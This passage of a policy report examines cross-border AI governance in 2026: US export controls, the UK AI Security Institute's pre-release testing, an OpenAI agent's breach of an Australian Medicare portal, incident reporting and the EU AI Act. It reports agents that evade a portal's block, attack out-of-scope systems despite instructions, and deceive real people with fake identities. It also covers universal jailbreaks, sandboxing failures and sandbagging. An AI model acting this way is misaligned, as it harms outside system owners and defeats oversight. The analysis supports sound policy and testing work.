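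In Britain, the Solicitors Journal's *What Anthropic’s model shutdown means for AI law and contracts* (2026) urged lawyers to review contract clauses on suspension and export controls. Better clauses can determine who pays for an interruption, but they cannot require Anthropic to break American law. A second supplier outside the United States or an open-weight model would protect customers abroad better, and either would cost a government far less than building a frontier model.

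The same article compares the order to American export controls on encryption in the 1990s, which failed once strong encryption was freely available around the world. Frontier models are easier to control because most run on their developers' servers and need a lot of hardware. But this advantage may not last long. Anthropic predicted in June that many other companies would have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months, and GLM-5.3 had similar hacking skills by September.

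### One government's decision for every country

The order showed that a home state can stop a closed model everywhere within hours. If Fable 5 had been helping criminals shut down power grids, people in every country would have wanted Washington to act that quickly. But other governments could neither see the evidence nor take part in the decision. British citizens lost access the same evening as everyone else, though Britain had one of the few institutes that tested the model before release.

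Home states may review releases too little when other countries bear most of the harm. A ban on foreign users reverses this incentive because it harms mostly foreigners. The home state might restrict access too readily or leave a restriction in place too long.

Americans lost access in June only because Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign nationals. American companies, security experts and members of Congress therefore had their own reasons to want the order explained or lifted. Greenberg Traurig now advises companies to identify which of their users are foreign nationals. If developers learn to do the same, a future order could cut off the rest of the world while Americans continue to use the model, and officials in Washington would face much less pressure to lift the order.

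Anthropic wants Congress to let the government block unsafe releases through a process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. Such a law could give a developer reasons and a chance to respond before a shutdown. It would not help ENISA or a hospital in Toronto unless it also required officials to warn foreign governments, share the evidence with them and weigh the harm a shutdown would do abroad.

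## The UK AI Security Institute and testing across borders

Britain had no say in the June export order, but it had its own evidence about the models because its AI Security Institute (AISI) had already tested them. A minister told the House of Lords that month that AISI was one of the few organisations to receive Mythos and Fable before their launch, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The British government set up the institute in November 2023, when it hosted the first AI safety summit, and moved it into the prime minister's department in July 2026. AISI mainly tests products from developers under another government's authority.

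### How AISI tests an unreleased model

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others give AISI access to models before deployment under voluntary agreements, as Sandle reported for Reuters in August 2026. No British law requires them to, so each company decides which models AISI gets, in what version and for how long. The companies gain expertise they can't hire. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* explains that only governments can run some national security tests, because these require very sensitive knowledge. For instance, a developer may not know whether its model's advice on making a nerve agent would work.

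Testers need a version of a model without filters to measure its abilities, since a refusal would hide what the model can do. They also need the version that customers will use, so that they can test its safeguards. According to the UK government, AISI's staff took minutes to find a universal jailbreak for one generation of models and several hours for the next, about a 40-fold increase. They still found some way around the safeguards of every system they tested.

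The developer sees AISI's test results and can fix faults before launch. Ministers may see them too. For example, the prime minister received AISI's findings on OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra before publication, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. If the results are bad, AISI can warn the developer, the government and the public, but it can't block the release or order a fix.

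### The test of GPT-6.2 Astra

AISI published those findings on 1 December 2026. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network, and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it. The fictional company does sensitive commercial research. Each model started on a computer connected to the network but had no login, and it had to gain administrative control of the research division's Windows machines. AISI did not tell the models how to do this and had not planted a weakness for them to find. The figures below come from Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) and Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

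| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate may be somewhat below 100%, since a model that succeeds 78% of the time would still succeed in all 12 attempts about 5% of the time. Even so, Astra's result was a large advance in eight months. In April the best model, Mythos Preview, finished AISI's easier 32-step network, the type later used to test Kimi K3, in three of ten attempts, according to *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

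Several things made Zero Energy easier to attack than a real company with good security. A configuration error let the models reach internal systems that AISI had meant to shield from them. The network had automatic protection but no security staff to notice an intruder and respond. AISI had also switched off one of Windows' built-in defences, and the models ran without OpenAI's safeguards against hacking. But the models may be capable of more than their scores show. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said the results do not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, but he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own.

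OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra about two weeks before AISI published these results. The company replied that AISI had tested a pre-release version, and that the public version had tighter safeguards against the riskier kinds of hacking. British officials concentrated on defence. Haigh urged organisations to patch flaws within hours and to assume that any cyber risk analysis from 2025 or earlier is out of date. He expects open-weight models with similar skills during 2027.

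AISI also tests whether agents stay within their instructions. In its simulations, GPT-6 Astra attacked software outside the scope of its task more often than two earlier OpenAI models did, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Such testing can affect outsiders. During a routine hacking evaluation in July 2026, agents running on Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol took deceptive actions against real people and organisations. The Indian Express reported that one agent created fake online identities while seeking a human's approval to run malicious code. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, said that the actions failed and that AISI quickly stopped them.

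AISI's researchers then recreated the episode in simulations. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) found that Mythos 5 frequently attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. AISI ran Zero Energy with no internet connection.

### The dispute over access in autumn 2026

On 1 September 2026 Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to a set of American organisations and did not give it to AISI. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reports that Anthropic had never before left AISI out of pre-release testing. Anthropic stated the restriction to American organisations in its announcement, and AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged the lack of access in a letter to a parliamentary committee, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold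 new AI models*.

The White House's role is known only from press reports. On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. It cited two unnamed people, one a senior administration official, according to CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*. An unnamed British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, adds that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and that both companies declined to comment.

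The American official told Politico that Washington wanted to secure its own systems before developers shared the models with partners. This is a reasonable aim, similar to Project Glasswing's, and it fits the June executive order, which gives officials access before "other trusted partners". The official said the policy was for the US to review every new frontier model first, "because they're American companies". Yet only weeks earlier, AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release. Either American officials had already finished reviewing that model, or they applied the policy less consistently than the official suggested.

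Britain wanted the same head start for its own defences. It argued in public that the risks cross national borders and that no country can tackle them alone. It also had a political reason to want access to the models. Prime Minister Andy Burnham was presenting Britain as an "honest broker" on AI and wanted AISI to play a leading role in regulation, according to Business Standard. AISI can hardly do that without such access. Some British officials saw a "wider protectionist shift" among American technology companies, according to the Financial Times.

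Anthropic said it was coordinating with the US government to expand access to international partners, but did not explain why AISI had to wait. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* attributes the decision to the White House request. That is plausible, but Anthropic has not confirmed it.

Testing second can leave too little time to act on the results. Suppose a developer plans to launch a model 35 days after finishing it, and American officials use the full 30 days that the executive order allows. British testers would then have five days. They could run a test like Zero Energy, but the developer would probably not have time to fix a serious fault and have the model retested before launch.

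On 11 October The Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed the request after lobbying by Narayan. The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models* said the White House and both companies did not immediately respond to Reuters. In a speech the next day, Narayan said Britain had worked with the US government and developers to "retain" access. The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* reported that he mentioned talks at the United Nations and a gathering of AI developers that King Charles hosted in Scotland.

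The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* notes that ministers have never confirmed that AISI lost access to anything beyond Mythos 5.1. The only model Narayan named was Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but the reported request concerned OpenAI and Anthropic. AISI's test of a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra is better evidence that the reversal was real, at least for OpenAI. NDTV Profit reports that when Bloomberg asked whether the arrangement would last, Narayan was confident about the latest models but said that a country reliant on others' technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

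### The international network and its joint tests

Governments at an AI summit in Seoul agreed in May 2024 to link their institutes. The resulting International Network of AI Safety Institutes began work that November. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member. The British and American institutes also worked outside the network in late 2024 to test Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 jointly before deployment, according to AISI's *Blog*.

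In December 2025 the members dropped "safety" from the group's name, renaming it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator. CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* describes a shift towards comparable, scientific evaluation and away from institutional safety frameworks. The narrower aim probably makes it easier to keep the United States involved, because governments with different interests can agree on how to run a test more easily than on which results should stop a release. The US institute, CAISI, intends to "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network's discussions, according to NIST (2026).

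NAAIMES members met in Seoul in July 2026 and completed their first guidance document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It advises evaluators to define what a test is for, keep settings and scoring comparable, make a proper effort to bring out the model's abilities, and keep logs, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

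The network has also run three joint testing exercises, mainly to improve its methods. In the first, a pilot, members tested a model on two software platforms, Inspect and Moonshot (unrelated to the Chinese developer). According to NIST, they then examined how differences in their methods affected the results.

The second exercise used two open-weight models and ten languages: English, Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. Members produced 6,000 new translated prompts, ran more than 130,000 prompts on cybersecurity, and set 40 hacking tasks for agents, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages*. Japan also compared results in Japanese and English on a hacking benchmark, according to Singapore AISI's *Improving methodologies for AI model evaluations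 across global languages*.

All members except the United States took part in the third exercise, which tested agents. Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led a separate part on hacking. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the 158 tasks in Singapore's part, half about fraud and half about leaks, in English and eight other languages. Kenya wrote ten of the fraud tasks. The agents ran on two models, a large closed one and a smaller open-weight one. Two more models acted as judges, and people who knew the languages checked their verdicts.

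In one type of task, a user asks the agent to post some tweets from a file, and one of them contains a password. The agent passes if it leaves the password out or asks the user what to do. It fails if it posts the password. It also fails if it refuses the whole job, because a useless agent is not a safe product. An institute that counted every refusal as safe would pass an agent that refused the job, so the two institutes would publish different scores for the same behaviour.

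The exercise therefore measured how often human graders and the judge models disagreed. Some of this disagreement is hard to avoid, because graders can interpret the intent of a task differently. Translation adds to the problem, because the agents used software tools written in English and the institutes had to discuss which parts of the code to translate. They also wrote some of the tools by hand, because tools simulated by a language model would have given different outputs on each run.

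Institutes can also reach different conclusions because they choose different tasks. The Chinese model GLM-5.2 looked weaker on AISI's longer attacks than in CAISI's estimate, so a government that read only CAISI's estimate would have thought the model slightly more dangerous than a government that read both institutes' results.

### Can one country rely on another's test?

Under mutual recognition, one country accepts another's test results instead of repeating the test. The network's guidance makes results easier to compare but does not commit any member to accept them. There is a good case for sharing the work. At the median cost, 12 runs of GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy come to only about $2,000, but a small institute could not easily spend five months building a test network like Zero Energy, let alone keep replacing it as models improve.

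Evidence that a model is dangerous is easier to reuse than evidence that it is safe. A model that can break into a well-protected network in a British test has the same skill when someone uses it against a bank in Nairobi. But GPT-5.6 Sol's failure on Zero Energy is weak evidence about the danger it poses to a hospital with ten-year-old software. Zero Energy also had no cloud services, which most organisations now use. Safeguards that hold in English may fail in languages that AISI did not test. A country can therefore reasonably act on another's warning without repeating the tests. If the result is reassuring, it can do fewer checks of its own but should still do some.

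Secrecy makes it harder for governments to judge test results from other countries. Canada's institute recommends that evaluators state their purpose and methods but withhold sensitive details, such as test material on chemical, biological or nuclear hazards and insights into jailbreaks. Publishing these details could help attackers, and published test questions could end up in a model's training data. But a government that receives only the conclusion has to trust the tester. Close allies may learn more. A British minister told Parliament in 2025 that AISI would share its research with allies (Parallel Parliament, 2025), and AISI agreed in 2026 to share findings with Australia's institute. A country without such an agreement may see only the published summary.

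France's institute advises evaluators with few resources to begin by asking what decision a test will inform and which results would change it. A small country that cannot keep a model off the internet gains little from repeating tests of the model's hacking skills. It could gain more from testing the safeguards in its own languages, because the results could determine whether its schools or clinics use the model.

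Results also go out of date. AISI later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished the 32-step network in six of ten attempts instead of three, though the difference could be chance. The newer version also finished Cooling Tower, a second simulated network that no model had finished before, in three of ten attempts. AISI warns that a model's abilities can jump without a new release. A country that accepts a foreign result therefore needs to know which version the evaluators tested, in which languages, with what budget and with which safeguards on, and should ask for a new test when any of these changes.

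A buyer might also mistake testing for approval. AISI does not certify models as safe, and a company can truthfully advertise that AISI tested its model even if the results were alarming. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into Zero Energy on every attempt, and it was on sale before the public knew. A foreign ministry that heard only that British experts had tested the model could wrongly conclude that they had approved it.

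A country that relies on AISI's results also depends on its access to models. In May 2026, when a member of Parliament asked whether voluntary commitments were enough, Narayan pointed to rules on how people use AI and to new powers over illegal content from chatbots, according to Parallel Parliament's *Oral Answers to Questions* (2026). Neither entitles AISI to test a model before release. Parliament could require such testing before a model can be sold in Britain, but that would not cover Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic did not offer there. AISI can test a model like that only if the developer agrees and Washington does not object. Burnham's proposed Manchester Compact, which includes independent checks, would change this only if the United States joined.

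## An OpenAI agent in an Australian government system and the reporting of incidents

Outside testers such as AISI usually see a model shortly before its release. In June 2026, a model that OpenAI was still testing internally broke into an Australian government website, and the government did not hear about it until September.

OpenAI had given the agent the harmless task of researching medical spending. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government statistics agency, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on almost 100 pages of emails and texts released to parliament. The agent then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Researchers use the portal to look up totals for health spending and drug subsidies. When the portal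 blocked a request, the agent got around the restriction.

The agent read parts of the portal's internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records, personal information or passwords, deleted anything, or kept a way to regain access. The government also said the agent had not accessed any personal information. ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) reports that Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the information the agent accessed "not particularly sensitive" and said it had since been made public.

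The agent also visited two state government websites. Marles said it had behaved as a member of the public might, both there and at the Institute of Health and Welfare, according to The Free Press Journal (2026). The documents released later cast doubt on his claim about the institute.

### From June to September

The dates below are Australian. It was still 18 June in California when the agent got in, so many accounts give that date.

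| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the access |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gets into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI has the incident on record by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal | 83 |
| 11 September | Staff find the email in a daily check | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the flaw and tells the national cyber authorities | 88 |
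| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute know | 92 |
| 22 September | OpenAI gives officials a technical briefing | 95 |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces the breach (23 September in New York, where he was speaking) | 97 |

OpenAI found the access while reviewing old test runs, after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July. It said it had wanted to finish investigating before giving agencies a detailed account, but later accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Marles met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in early September and said Altman did not mention the breach, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026).

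Australia lost time too, because Services Australia took 12 days to ask for details after OpenAI offered a briefing by email. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the portal's owners had also failed to notice the intrusion for almost three months, and that Albanese asked investigators to find out why. The government has since closed the portal, which was an old system, and moved the data.

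### Internal use as a form of deployment

Neither a law that applied only after a model's public release nor a condition on market access would have covered this incident. The agent also lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, so a model still inside the company can be more dangerous to outsiders than the version the company later sells.

The Medicare portal was one of several outside systems that OpenAI's agents reached in 2026. Forlini (2026) traces the Hugging Face attack to internal tests of an unreleased model that began on 7 May. OpenAI learned of the attack a week after it happened, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI's agents also took over a dormant German wiki that spring and intruded into RubyGems, a repository of software packages. AISI had a similar problem in July, when agents it was testing took deceptive actions against real people.

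These cases are a good reason to treat use inside a company as deployment. But requiring approval for every internal run would make little sense, because OpenAI's review covered "billions" of them and a developer that needed permission for each would do less testing. A model in a properly sealed environment cannot break into a foreign server, although someone could still steal its weights. Special duties could instead begin when a developer lets an agent act on the open internet, because outsiders then bear some of the risk.

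Such a trigger would also make monitoring easier. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 of a developer's 2 billion runs break into someone else's system. An automated monitor catches all 20 but also wrongly flags one harmless run in 100,000, or about 20,000 runs. At half an hour each, checking these false alarms takes 10,000 hours, roughly a year's work for five people. If only 1% of the runs can reach the internet, the developer can monitor just those 20 million for break-ins and would have about 200 false alarms, which take 100 hours to check. The monitor would still catch all 20 break-ins, and staff could find them among the flagged runs in days.

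### What a reporting system needs

Developers and governments first need to agree on what counts as an incident. OpenAI knew about the German wiki but chose not to disclose it, later explaining that it was not a security incident, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain*. A definition based on serious harm might also exclude the Medicare access, since Albanese called its direct effects minor. A better test would be whether an agent entered or changed an outside system without the owner's permission, which would exclude ordinary visits to public web pages. The failed attempt at the Institute of Health and Welfare would then be a near miss, which is also worth reporting because the next attempt may succeed.

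There must also be a reporting deadline. It is fairer to start it when the developer discovers the incident, because a deadline that ran from the day of the access would have expired before OpenAI knew anything. But a developer could avoid that deadline by not looking for incidents, so the rule must also require monitoring. The first notice can be short. If OpenAI had sent one within 72 hours of 12 August, Services Australia would have had it by 15 August, 26 days earlier than it did. During those days, the flaw was still there for a criminal to find. The agency's staff did not start checking and fixing it until about 14 September, at least 33 days after OpenAI had the incident on record. Home Affairs Minister Tony Burke said that the time between someone detecting a flaw and someone exploiting it had fallen from about two and a half years to about 10 hours, according to HeadTopics' *Australia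 to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*.

A fast notice is of little use if it goes to the wrong place. OpenAI emailed an address meant for tips from the public, where the message sat for almost 36 hours, instead of Services Australia's round-the-clock security centre. Each country could name one office to receive these notices, with staff always on duty and a way to confirm that a message really comes from the developer. That office would find the owner of the affected system, which a company in San Francisco may struggle to do. In Australia, such an office could also have saved most of the nine days that the news took to reach the prime minister's office, though not the 29 days that OpenAI took to send the email.

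Reports need protection for two reasons. They may describe a flaw that nobody has fixed, so recipients have to keep the details secret for a while. In this case, government staff worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready. A report may also be evidence against the company that sends it. Albanese said the inquiry would consider whether OpenAI could face criminal charges, and a developer's lawyers may well advise it to say nothing until they know the answer. A government can reduce this problem by promising not to use a report against its sender, but only if the company reports promptly, while remaining free to prosecute on other evidence.

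Finally, governments need a common record of incidents. The owners of the German wiki, Hugging Face and the Medicare portal were in different countries or industries, and none could see that their own incident was part of a pattern. Members of the US Congress could not find out either. After the Hugging Face attack, Greg Casar and Pat Ryan asked OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases, and Ryan said that the company refused to answer, according to Fortune (2026). When OpenAI replied to Casar on 31 August, it had known about the Medicare access for at least 19 days.

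The record can leave out details from the original report. The owner of the portal needs to know the exact flaw at once. To check their own logs, officials in Canada or Kenya only need to know that agents sent to look up statistics have started breaking into the sites that hold them. Sending all reports through the home state would be simpler for developers, but the US government might then decide who learns of a flaw and when, as it did with access to Mythos. It would be safer for the developer to notify the affected country directly and the developer's home state at the same time.

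### Existing duties and promises

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell a suitable authority. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, sets a limit of 72 hours. OpenAI also published a voluntary scheme, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, on 16 September 2026. Misalignment here means behaviour that conflicts with a model's instructions, goals or safety limits. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* gives the scheme's targets for publication. The table applies each time limit to the Medicare case, assuming it started on 12 August.

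| Rule or promise | Time limit | Latest date for a report |
|---|---|---|
| New York | 72 hours | 15 August |
| California | 15 days | 27 August |
| OpenAI, minor investigation | 12 business days | 28 August |
| OpenAI, complex investigation | None | None |
| What OpenAI did | – | 10 September |

Any of the three deadlines would have made the news public about two weeks earlier or more, but none of the rules that set them clearly covers the case. California's definition includes loss of control of a model only if it causes death or bodily injury. It also includes a model that deceives its developer to escape controls, but only if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The Medicare access probably meets neither test. Even if it did, the report would go to an office in California, which may pass it to the federal government and other state agencies. The law does not mention foreign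 governments. It partly covers internal use, because large developers must send the same office summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from using their own models.

OpenAI decides which track of its scheme a case belongs in. Complex cases, including those where it may have to notify someone outside the company, go on the track with no timetable, so it would probably have had no deadline for disclosing the Medicare access. The scheme also concerns publication, but the owner of a vulnerable system needs a private warning more urgently.

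European Union law comes closer. It requires serious incidents to be reported within 15 days and the most severe within two, but those reports go to the EU's AI Office. The countries and companies that signed the Paris Call in November have promised to share alerts about serious incidents but have not set a deadline.

OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged to an Australian parliamentary inquiry that notification is currently up to them, and said they would welcome a legal duty to report, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to the inquiry on 6 October and said the company would now notify affected parties immediately, even with partial information. OpenAI is also reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025. Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, told the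 inquiry that his company had found no unauthorised access to Australian government sites and would have reported any within days, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). However, The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* notes that Anthropic, Meta and Moonshot AI had all recently reported misalignment incidents months after they happened.

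### What Australia plans to do

On 10 November Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review by government agencies. The government has not published the review's findings, and Albanese suggested this was for national security reasons. One recommendation is to consider requiring that misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents caused by agents be reported within a time limit. Another is to explore protection for developers who report incidents and near misses, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). These measures would fill several of the gaps, but EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the published recommendations create no duty and set no start date. The government plans to introduce a bill in 2027.

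The government also wants a new regulator that can impose large penalties on companies that fail to report incidents quickly or that refuse independent checks of their models. The proposed obligations include security controls at every stage of development, so they could cover internal tests like OpenAI's. Australia could enforce them fairly easily against a company with customers and offices in the country. A foreign developer that does no business in Australia could ignore a fine, even though its agents can reach Australian websites just as easily.

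The review also suggests considering a criminal offence for a company that fails to take reasonable steps to prevent harm by a model it develops. The AI researcher Toby Walsh supports criminal liability for the people in charge, arguing that AI companies are too rich for fines to deter them. Police have not investigated OpenAI, because nobody formally reported a crime. Albanese did not directly answer when reporters asked whether the company had escaped charges because it had broken no law, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). If the offence were based on reasonable steps, prosecutors would not have to prove that anyone at OpenAI intended the break-in. The offence could also make developers more reluctant to report incidents, unless the promised protection is clear.

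### Containment standards and an incident registry

In October 2026, about 400 scientists signed a letter calling for an incident registry and containment standards, which would specify how developers must isolate models from outside systems during testing. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, disagreed and described the incidents as engineering failures.

Some evidence supports LeCun's description. In a letter to Altman on 2 September, the Office of Rep. Greg Casar (2026) wrote that OpenAI's answers about the July incidents revealed "improper sandboxing" and other security errors. Kwon called the Australian breaches "not super sophisticated". If better-built test environments would have stopped the agents, poor security can explain what happened without a theory of rogue AI.

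But this is a weak argument against the scientists' two requests. Containment is itself an engineering problem, and engineers in fields such as aviation rely on shared standards and incident records because other companies are often about to make the same mistake. LeCun's view matters more for deciding what the standards should require. If the failures are only in the test environment, stronger barriers may be enough. But the Medicare agent also kept going after the portal had refused it, although nobody had asked it to. A developer that fixed only the barrier would still have a model that tends to look for ways around barriers, and customers would eventually use that model on the open internet.

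## The European Union's rules for models built elsewhere

Much of what Australia plans to require is already law in the European Union, and the law applies to developers in any country. The EU's AI Act of 2024 covers both AI models and the products that companies build on them. A developer in San Francisco or Beijing must follow the Act's rules for general-purpose models to place one on the market in any of the EU's 27 countries. The amended text, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), defines this as supplying the model for distribution or use in the Union as part of a commercial activity, even if it is free.

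A developer based outside the EU must first appoint an authorised representative, a person or firm inside the Union that deals with regulators on its behalf. The representative checks that the developer has prepared the required documents, and it keeps copies for ten years after launch. If the representative has reason to think the developer is breaking the rules, it must resign and tell the regulator why.

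These rules depend on where the developer offers a model, not on where the model does harm. Mythos 5.1 was probably outside the rules when Anthropic released it only to American organisations, although an agent running on such a model could break into a European server. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, using a model inside a company also counts as offering it if that use is essential to a product or service for others, or affects the rights of people in the EU.

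### Duties for ordinary and advanced models

The Act sets basic duties for all general-purpose models and adds more for those with "systemic risk", meaning the most advanced models, which could cause large-scale harm. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, hacking, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights among these risks.

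| Duty | Open model without systemic risk | Closed model without systemic risk | Any model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documents for regulators | No | Yes | Yes |
| Information for companies building on the model | No | Yes | Yes |
| Policy for complying with EU copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of the training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Representative in the EU, for a foreign developer | No | Yes | Yes |
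| Evaluation, including attempts to make the model misbehave | No | No | Yes |
| Assessment and reduction of systemic risks | No | No | Yes |
| Reports of serious incidents | No | No | Yes |
| Protection of the model and its hardware against intruders | No | No | Yes |

A model counts as open in this table only if its weights are downloadable, its licence lets people use, change and redistribute it, and its developer publishes information about its architecture and use. Models under the newer Chinese licences that restrict large commercial users may therefore not qualify.

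Developers must assess the dangers of developing a model as well as those of selling and using it.

Developers must report an incident only if it is "serious", meaning that it leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights. If an agent got into a Portuguese statistics portal and damaged nothing, as OpenAI's agent did in Australia, the developer could argue that it had nothing to report. The Act requires reports "without undue delay" but doesn't set a number of days. The limits of two to 15 days come from the Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to following the Act.

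### The threshold of 10²⁵ operations

The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are single additions or multiplications. A developer can estimate the number before training begins:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

*UberWeb* (2026), a paper on training data, calls this the standard approximation. Passing a token through the model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. A model with 405 billion parameters trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, the size of Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, therefore needs:

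6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵

That is 3.8 times the threshold, so the model falls under the stricter rules. The Commission's guidelines also give an example of a much smaller model. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* describes it as having 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens. Training it took 7.5 × 10²² operations, as the formula predicts. This is slightly below the 10²³ operations that the Commission uses to identify general-purpose models.

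The formula needs a correction for "mixture of experts" models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. *UberWeb* counts only those active parameters. DeepSeek's R1 has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion for each token, and its base model was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The corrected formula gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the threshold, so the presumption of systemic risk would not apply to R1.

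The European Commission's (2025) guidelines also allow developers to estimate compute from their hardware. For example, 16,000 chips that each sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second for 70 days perform about 3.9 × 10²⁵ operations in total. An official who doubts a developer's token count could check it against such an estimate, if the developer's records of chips and running time are accurate.

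Training compute is an imperfect measure of risk because developers keep finding ways to reach the same level of ability with less of it. If the compute needed halved each year, a model as capable as the 405-billion-parameter one would need only 4.7 × 10²⁴ operations three years later, so it would fall below the threshold while being just as dangerous. Developers can also train a small model on a larger one's answers, or give a finished model more time and computing power for each task, which raised success rates in the AI Security Institute's tests. Training compute also doesn't measure whether a model's safeguards work or how many people use it.

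The threshold also covers models that are no longer advanced. Llama 3.1 dates from 2024 and is far behind current models, but it remains above the line. Still, compute has an advantage over tests of ability because a developer knows roughly how much it will use months before there is a finished model to test. Compute figures also don't depend on evaluations, in which a model could hide its ability by underperforming.

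The Act provides ways to correct some of these errors. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its panel of independent scientists. The developer of a model above the threshold can argue that the model is an exception, but must supply the evidence. The European Commission's *Article 51* requires the Commission to update the threshold when improvements in algorithms or hardware make this necessary. The threshold was still 10²⁵ in the text as of July 2026.

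### Who signed the Code of Practice

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published on 10 July 2025, gives companies a recognised way to show that they comply. Independent experts wrote it after consulting developers, researchers and others. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) describes three chapters. The transparency and copyright chapters apply to all general-purpose models, and the safety and security chapter applies to models with systemic risk. Under the safety and security chapter, a company writes down how it will manage these risks and sends a report on each such model to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises model developers.

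Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews that about 26 companies were among the first to sign, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta did not sign, and DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot are not on the Commission's list of signatories.

Companies that don't sign the Code must still obey the Act, so Meta's refusal does not exempt its models. These companies must show the Commission that they comply in some other adequate way, which may take more work. They also lose a possible advantage if they are fined, because the Commission takes commitments under the Code into account when it sets the amount. Llama 3.1 and R1 were both on the market before the duties began on 2 August 2025, so their developers have until August 2027 to comply.

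### No approval before release

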